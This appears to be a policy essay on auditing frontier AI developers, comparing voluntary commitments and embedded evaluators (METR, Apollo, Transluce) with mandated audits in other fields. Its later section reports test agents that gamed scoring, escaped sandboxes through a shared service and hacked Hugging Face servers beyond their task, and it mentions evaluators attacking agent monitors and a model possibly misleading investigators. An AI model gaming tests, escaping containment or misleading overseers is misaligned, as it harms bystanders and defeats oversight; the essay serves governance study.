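In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect the models' weights and report the models' limitations. Nine more companies signed later. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but the journalists O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, which California now requires of large developers.

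Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In a report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a process in which a developer's own staff assess a model's capabilities and then the measures meant to reduce its risks. Outsiders can confirm or supplement either step "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to each member. Evaluators have their own body, the AI Evaluator Forum, and can cite its AEF-1 standard on minimum access when they negotiate with developers, but a developer can still turn away an evaluator who insists on it.

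Government testing also depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that those three companies have also agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation, including for tests like Zero Energy.

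President Trump added another voluntary route on 2 June 2026, with an executive order that lets developers submit new models to federal cybersecurity agencies for review (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised developers to consider first how much access the government would get and how it would protect the models. In August, officials met the leading companies and produced a framework for these reviews, but the government did not publish it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Without the framework, the public will not know what a reviewed model has passed. In September, a coalition letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the President to publish it.

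The most recent instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

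*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no set date by which to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The published commitments also don't specify what the auditor may see, which models the audit covers or whether anyone will publish the findings. They address control but let each company set its own minimum standards, and they don't mention interpretability. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

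### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to relevant staff. They searched what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

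The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The average is somewhat inflated, because companies scored 92% on watermarking and similar ways of labelling AI-generated audio and images. Many of them passed those questions automatically because they don't make audio or image models. Without the four watermarking questions, the average would be about 47%.

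Companies did much better on some promises than on others. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their adversarial testing covered every risk the commitments listed. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but the highest possible average is 21%, because eleven companies scored zero and none earned more than two of the three points.) None of the 30 questions concerned interpretability or the monitoring of a company's own AI agents.

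A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was generous in other respects, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

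The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising to. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but this gap doesn't show that membership improves behaviour. The members build many of the most capable models, so promises about such models suit them better than they suit a company like Salesforce.

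Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the seven original signatories what they had done and got answers from six. The magazine found progress on adversarial testing and watermarking, and less on sharing information or helping outsiders report flaws. The two checks largely agree, but both relied on companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence that the public could not check the promises than that companies broke them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies report what they changed as a result.

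### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluator METR has been able to check far more of Anthropic's public claims. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work of the company or its users. METR had read an unredacted version of the report and other unpublished material.

METR's next review, in May 2026, was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate. Part of it came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after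 the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In an updated review, METR assessed the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report.

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report disclosed that one of the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but eleven months is a long time for a safeguard to have a gap, and voluntary review did not find it sooner.

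METR had meanwhile begun a much larger project to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

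METR's evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and data on computing power, and could ask researchers to explain the numbers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. It was therefore reviewing company records, and had to trust that Anthropic had run the benchmarks properly.

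During the project, Anthropic announced broader terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact material in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories. METR can disclose that Anthropic required a redaction and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

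On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of about 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

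The result cast doubt on Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

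Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it was misleading because a reader would have thought the company had ruled out something it privately considered plausible. The difference mattered for Anthropic's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

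Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's main estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help competing laboratories move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

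Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how a company doubled the speed of its research would be very useful to its competitors, and publishing them might make the whole industry less safe. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and readers could not tell which was true. One remedy would be to show the evidence to someone else in confidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee could then read what METR read, whether or not Anthropic agreed.

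The case is good evidence that voluntary review can correct a company's public statements. METR contradicted Anthropic on a sensitive subject, and Anthropic let it publish. But the correction came twelve weeks after the risk report, which is a long delay if the question is whether AI research is accelerating, and METR had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

### What voluntary review does well

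Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. The accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors about three months after they signed it, while Illinois passed its law in July 2026 and will not require audits until 2028. This comparison slightly overstates the accord's speed, because hiring an auditor is not the same as completing an audit. Speed still matters because a company can release several models in three months, and a slower process would miss them.

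Evaluators who work by agreement can also investigate questions that no legislature has thought of. No law in force required Anthropic to let outsiders measure how much AI was speeding up its research, or required the pilot that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In that pilot, METR studied the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR found that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Deep access therefore does not always require extensive secrecy, although the pilot may have involved fewer commercial secrets than the study of Anthropic's research.

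METR has also tested control measures by attacking the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. A legislature that wanted to require such tests could learn from these. Interpretability has probably benefited even more from developers' freedom to experiment. Anthropic chose to look inside its models for signs that they recognised when they were being tested, and nobody could have drafted a sensible legal duty to do this before its researchers showed that it was possible.

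Cooperation can also get an evaluator deeper access than a statute would. A company under legal compulsion may hand over only what the law specifies and contest the rest. At Anthropic, METR could ask researchers to explain unfamiliar data, and useful explanations are hard to compel. But companies are probably more open when they can redact what is published, so some of this extra access comes from letting the public see less. A statute could instead require more publication but give the evaluator less access. Which arrangement gives better assurance depends on how much people trust the evaluator.

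### Where it falls short

Companies choose whether to take part, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to decline. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments, but not xAI. Good results from volunteers may therefore give too favourable a picture of the industry, and a regulator that relied on them would know less about the companies that most need oversight.

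Developers also set most of the terms of voluntary assurance. Anthropic decides what falls within its redaction categories, and it wrote the thresholds METR used to judge its models. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold easier to apply, but a company that can redefine its thresholds can also move one it is about to cross.

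Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that there is much to audit yet. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that a wider group can work out what the standards should be. If she is right, the auditors hired under the accord will have to invent much of their standard as they go, and readers should ask what the auditors examined before giving their approval any weight. Auditors appointed under a statute would face the same difficulty.

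METR's independence is also open to question. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR's November reports weaken the objection about social ties, since an evaluator beholden to a company would probably not have announced, as METR did, that the company had redacted most of the best evidence, but they don't answer the objection about authority.

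Anthropic has compared METR's arrangement to that of the examiners who work inside large banks. A bank cannot send its examiners away after a critical report, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and a company that feared falling behind its competitors would have a reason to do so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and states that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal would best answer Gyges if it gave someone other than the company the power to end an evaluator's access.

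## Who would do the checking, and how mandated audits have worked elsewhere

A statute could stop a developer from dismissing its evaluator, but it would then have to specify who evaluates. The main candidates are government institutes, state-licensed private firms, and the non-profits that already do much of the outside checking. None of them seems to have enough people in 2026 to examine every frontier developer in depth.

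### Three candidates

Government institutes are best placed to carry out assessments that require classified information, such as judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic has reported that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested its models in a classified setting since 2024. The UK's AISI can call on the National Cyber Security Centre, as it did for Zero Energy. AISI is also comparatively well staffed, with more than 100 technical staff listed in 2025. It listed funding of about £66 million a year, which is less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a day.

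AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, still depend on developers' consent. The European Union has given its experts more leverage. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that a panel of 60 independent experts began work under the AI Act in June. The panel relies on others to test models, but if it issues an alert about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, the Commission can use its investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

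Licensed private verifiers hardly exist yet. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to certify verification organisations by 1 January 2028, the same day Illinois's audit duty begins. The FRONTIER Act's licences depend on Congress. Established firms could enter the market. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions Booz Allen, a defence contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Such firms can pay market salaries, and defence contractors already employ people with security clearances, but they have less experience of testing whether a frontier model would deceive its developer.

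The non-profits have that experience but few staff. OpenAI's latest programme gives an idea of the scale. In November 2026 the company announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that staff from four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards. METR and Transluce are non-profits, Goodfire is a company, and Apollo Research also offers a monitoring product. The terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

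| Organisation | What it will examine | Announced effort | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
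| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Covers one training run in the first phase |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | – | Works mainly for an audience of OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team will put in 24 person-months, nearly four times what METR spent on its study of Anthropic's research. A permanent team of six for each of ten developers would require 60 evaluators, and even that may be too few. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him as saying that auditors cannot cover a role they lack. If building a frontier model takes 20 kinds of expertise, ten audit teams with that range would need at least 200 people, and most of those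 who qualify could work for a developer instead.

Evaluators can use AI to do some of the reading, but this can leave them dependent on the developer they are checking. METR spent six days investigating the Hugging Face attack. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, which took about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied free. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and TNW reports that the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. A mandate should therefore fund computing as well as salaries, and let evaluators use another company's model.

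More staff would not help much without better access. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A regulator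 could demand wider access from the start, but only if the statute gave it that power.

Working inside a company may also affect an evaluator's results. Krywko describes research in which Transluce varied the apparent identity of the user while keeping the task the same. The differences were small on average, but models tended to respond more cautiously to people from AI laboratories. An evaluator using a company account could therefore see somewhat better behaviour than a customer would.

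### When the company chooses and pays

In most audits, the company being audited hires the auditor. An auditor who reports serious problems may lose the client, while one who misses them may never face consequences, because outsiders can rarely tell a careful audit from a careless one. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, which collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud.

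Evaluators who take no fee can still lose their access to a company. *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters report carried by Lost Coast Outpost, quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Access may matter as much as money to a group whose reputation and donations depend on having seen inside the leading companies. Transluce, for example, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves which staff Transluce sends, decides on its requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can, however, publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

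Companies can also shop for a favourable evaluator, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw that any competent evaluator has a 30% chance of missing. A developer assigned one evaluator has a 30% chance of getting a clean report. If it can consult five in private and publish only the most favourable report, that chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7^5), assuming the evaluators make independent mistakes. A law could prevent the simplest form of shopping by requiring developers to disclose every evaluator they engage and every report they receive.

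Personal and financial ties are harder to regulate. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told her that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier laboratories. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role in the new programme looks a lot like contract work.

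According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to the same arrangement among oil companies. Shared donors do not show that any particular finding was wrong, but a mandate needs checks that the public will believe. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy applies roughly this standard, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment.

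Putting evaluators inside companies may increase the pressure on them to be agreeable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that giving auditors a desk alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo made the same point about evaluators who go for drinks with the staff. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, so keeping them out of the building would make them less effective. Rotating evaluators between companies is a reasonable compromise, although each new evaluator would spend weeks learning how the company works.

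### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence about this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants continued under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

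Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. In response, plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

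This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them. But the researchers introduced random assignment together with central payment and repeat measurements, so the evidence does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential because they gave auditors a reason to fear being caught.

A second team can also repeat some frontier AI evaluations, such as permission checks, hacking tests and synthetic attacks on a monitor. A saved model is in one respect easier to recheck than a factory chimney, because its weights stay the same while emissions change from day to day. For these evaluations, a regulator could copy the Gujarat design closely and pay evaluators partly for results that others can reproduce.

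The limit in Gujarat was a number of milligrams per cubic metre, and anyone with the right equipment could check a reading against it. Two expert teams could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe is low, and no measurement would settle which was right. If the teams were paid for "accuracy", they would have an incentive to agree with whoever marked their work. A second opinion would still help, but the regulator should publish the disagreement instead of scoring it.

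### Remedies for a very small market

Anthropic has proposed several of the Gujarat remedies to governments. It suggests that agencies could license and rate evaluators, randomly assign highly rated ones to developers in high-stakes cases, and arrange pooled funding. It also suggests cooling-off periods. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so its support is evidence that a large developer thinks it could operate under them.

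If evaluators are assigned at random, an evaluator's next contract no longer depends on pleasing its last client. This works less well when there are only a few evaluators. If six are qualified and two have conflicts with a given developer, the agency has four to choose from, and perhaps only one of them understands the relevant risk. The agency could choose at random within each specialty. It would also have to rule on a developer's security objections itself, since a developer that could veto evaluators would regain some control over the choice.

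Pooled funding is easier to arrange. If a thorough yearly assessment costs $5 million and the law covers ten developers, a levy would have to raise $50 million a year, roughly an eighth of one percent of what Anthropic alone spends on computing at its current rate. The fund could also pay for evaluators' computing, so they would not need free credits. The statute would have to set the levy several years ahead so that developers could not reduce it after a year of bad findings.

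A cooling-off period makes evaluators wait before joining a company they have assessed, and makes a company's staff wait before evaluating it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the evaluators' voluntary standard, AEF-1, does not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. A developer could offer an evaluator a much better-paid job during an assessment. The law could forbid such negotiations with little downside. A two-year ban on joining the developer after the assessment would be harder to justify in such a small field, because many specialists would never become evaluators.

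Evaluators have proposed their own rules in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these rules, evaluators would have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies and would accept no reward that depends on their findings. This would exclude an arrangement like Andersen's at Enron. The rules don't address future access, so a developer would still have some influence over its evaluators unless someone else decided which ones came back.

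Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. That would favour evaluators who write well, and redactions could make a rigorous report look thin. It would be better for agencies to test evaluators by giving each one models with planted flaws, as auditing games do, and a fictitious company's records containing a few serious problems. The scores would expose incompetent evaluators, though they would not prove that an evaluator could find a flaw nobody had planned.

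Somebody also has to check the auditors' work. After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects firms that audit public companies and can fine them. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, its inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board chooses many of these audits because they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. The rates are still high for a profession with long-established standards and more than twenty years of inspections. A body overseeing AI auditors would have so few audits to inspect that it could reopen every one, if the law gave it access to the unredacted evidence.

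### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an audit requirement can fail before any audit takes place. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must have had the tools independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the tools. The law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

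For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). Most of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a missing report means that the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law.

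In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The published audits can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Their main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men throughout the year, but 30% of women in the first half and 45% in the second. If the same number of women applied in each half, the ratio for the whole year is 0.75. If the audit leaves out the first half, the ratio is 0.9. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law allows employers to exclude historical data as long as they disclose it, and that the city's rules let the auditor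 decide how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability among the problems they found when studying these audits. They work for an auditing firm that developed software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in audits but also first-hand knowledge of the practical problems.

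A frontier regulator would find the companies it covers more easily, because there are so few. The New York problem could still recur inside each company. If a developer decides which internal models are risky enough to report, the regulator might again be unable to tell why a report is missing. Requiring a signed list of every model in internal use, including those the developer considers exempt and its reasons, would let the regulator tell. New York's law also gave auditors a simple number to calculate. Frontier AI mostly lacks one, so auditors would have even more discretion than they have in New York.

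### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to what legislators are considering for frontier AI. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, such as risks to elections or children. Each company must also choose and pay an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year.

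To guard against conflicts of interest, the Act bars auditors from supplying related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after an audit, auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accepting a fee that depends on the result. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

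Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, most of them written by large accounting firms. Many gave a negative overall opinion, so paying the auditor did not guarantee a favorable report. But the overall opinion is not very informative, because a single failed obligation makes it negative. If a platform had a 98% chance of meeting each of 60 obligations, and these chances were independent, it would meet them all only about 30% of the time. A nearly compliant platform could therefore easily receive the same opinion as a reckless one. A frontier AI law should require auditors to give a separate conclusion on each claim and state their confidence in it.

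Auditors found it much easier to check whether a platform had a complaints procedure than whether it had adequately reduced a risk to elections. Auditors of frontier AI developers would have the same difficulty with catastrophic risk. If they found that a developer had followed its safety framework, readers might wrongly conclude that they had found the model safe.

The European Commission can investigate platforms without waiting for their audits. It opened a case against the platform X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions on matters the Commission was already investigating. The Digital Services Act also lets vetted researchers request platforms' data, so auditors are not the only outsiders who can assess the platforms. A legislature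 that copied the yearly audit but created no agency that can investigate for itself would leave out much of what makes the European system work.

### How banks check their own models

Banks have long used mathematical models to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on how to validate these models. Large banks treated the guidance as mandatory, although it was not a statute, because bank examiners used it in inspections.

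The guidance said a model should be checked by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval. They examined whether its theory and assumptions made sense, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. The guidance called this "effective challenge" and said it required incentives, competence and influence. Most of these checkers worked for the bank, so banks relied on separate reporting lines and on the government examiners who reviewed the results.

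Comparing predictions with outcomes works well when outcomes arrive every day. Under international banking rules from the 1990s, a bank that estimated its trading losses with its own model had to count the days when its actual loss exceeded an estimate that should hold 99% of the time. An accurate model would average 2.5 such days in 250 trading days. Five or more could increase the capital the bank had to hold. Even an accurate model had about an 11% chance of reaching five, so regulators scaled their response to the count and treated only ten or more as near proof that the model was wrong.

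An AI developer could do something similar for frequent, minor failures. It would predict how often its agents will exceed their permissions, then count how often they do. If the actual rate was much higher, the regulator could require tighter limits until the developer had explained the difference. This would test the developer's understanding of its agents, provided the monitoring caught most failures. Nobody can test an estimate of catastrophic risk this way, because even one catastrophic failure would be unacceptable.

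Internal validators can also give in to commercial pressure. In January 2012 JPMorgan approved a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of one of its investment offices. The office then lost more than $6 billion. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the bank had rushed the model into use and that the model depended on error-prone manual spreadsheets. The bank approved it less than a year after the guidance came out, with examiners on the premises. A frontier developer under pressure to release a model could put similar pressure on its own safety reviewers, so an outsider should be able to see when managers overruled them.

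In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a version that gives banks more freedom to match their checks to each model's risk. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can cover a credit-scoring formula but not an agent that reads customers' files, because it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. Banks must still manage the risks of using these systems. If supervisors with 15 years' experience of model validation were not ready to extend the guidance to them, a legislature should be cautious about writing banks' validation methods into an AI law. It could more safely copy how banks organise the work, with reviewers who did not build the model and government examiners who can read their reviews.

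## The argument for a legal mandate

Supporters of a legal mandate disagree about its details, but most rely on some version of the same argument. It has five premises:

1. Failures of frontier models can gravely harm people who never dealt with the developer.
2. Outsiders cannot judge a model's safety from what its developer chooses to publish.
3. Competition leads developers to spend too little on assurance.
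4. Voluntary practice does not close the gap.
5. A legal duty would.

Someone can accept the first four and still oppose a mandate, because a badly designed law could leave the problem in place.

### Premise 1: failures can harm outsiders

The best evidence so far is the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards and put the models in virtual computers that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service, and then to reach the internet through it.

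About 1,200 agents used this message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had already worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they got those answers. METR concluded that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task.

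Hugging Face had no part in the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems used by a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and by a user of another service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials and calling in outside specialists and law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose model had attacked it, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

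California sued OpenAI in November. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the public shares (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply may help OpenAI in court, but it supports the first premise. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

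The agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, and could have done far more harm with it if they had pursued a destructive goal. The damage stayed small partly because they were looking for information about a test. The attack injured nobody, Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and the damage was far below what state laws treat as catastrophic. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. This was about a week before OpenAI knew about the attack.

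The break-in therefore shows that a developer's mistake can seriously harm a bystander. The claim that such a mistake could kill many people is still an extrapolation, although GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy network make it harder to dismiss.

### Premise 2: outsiders cannot judge from what companies publish

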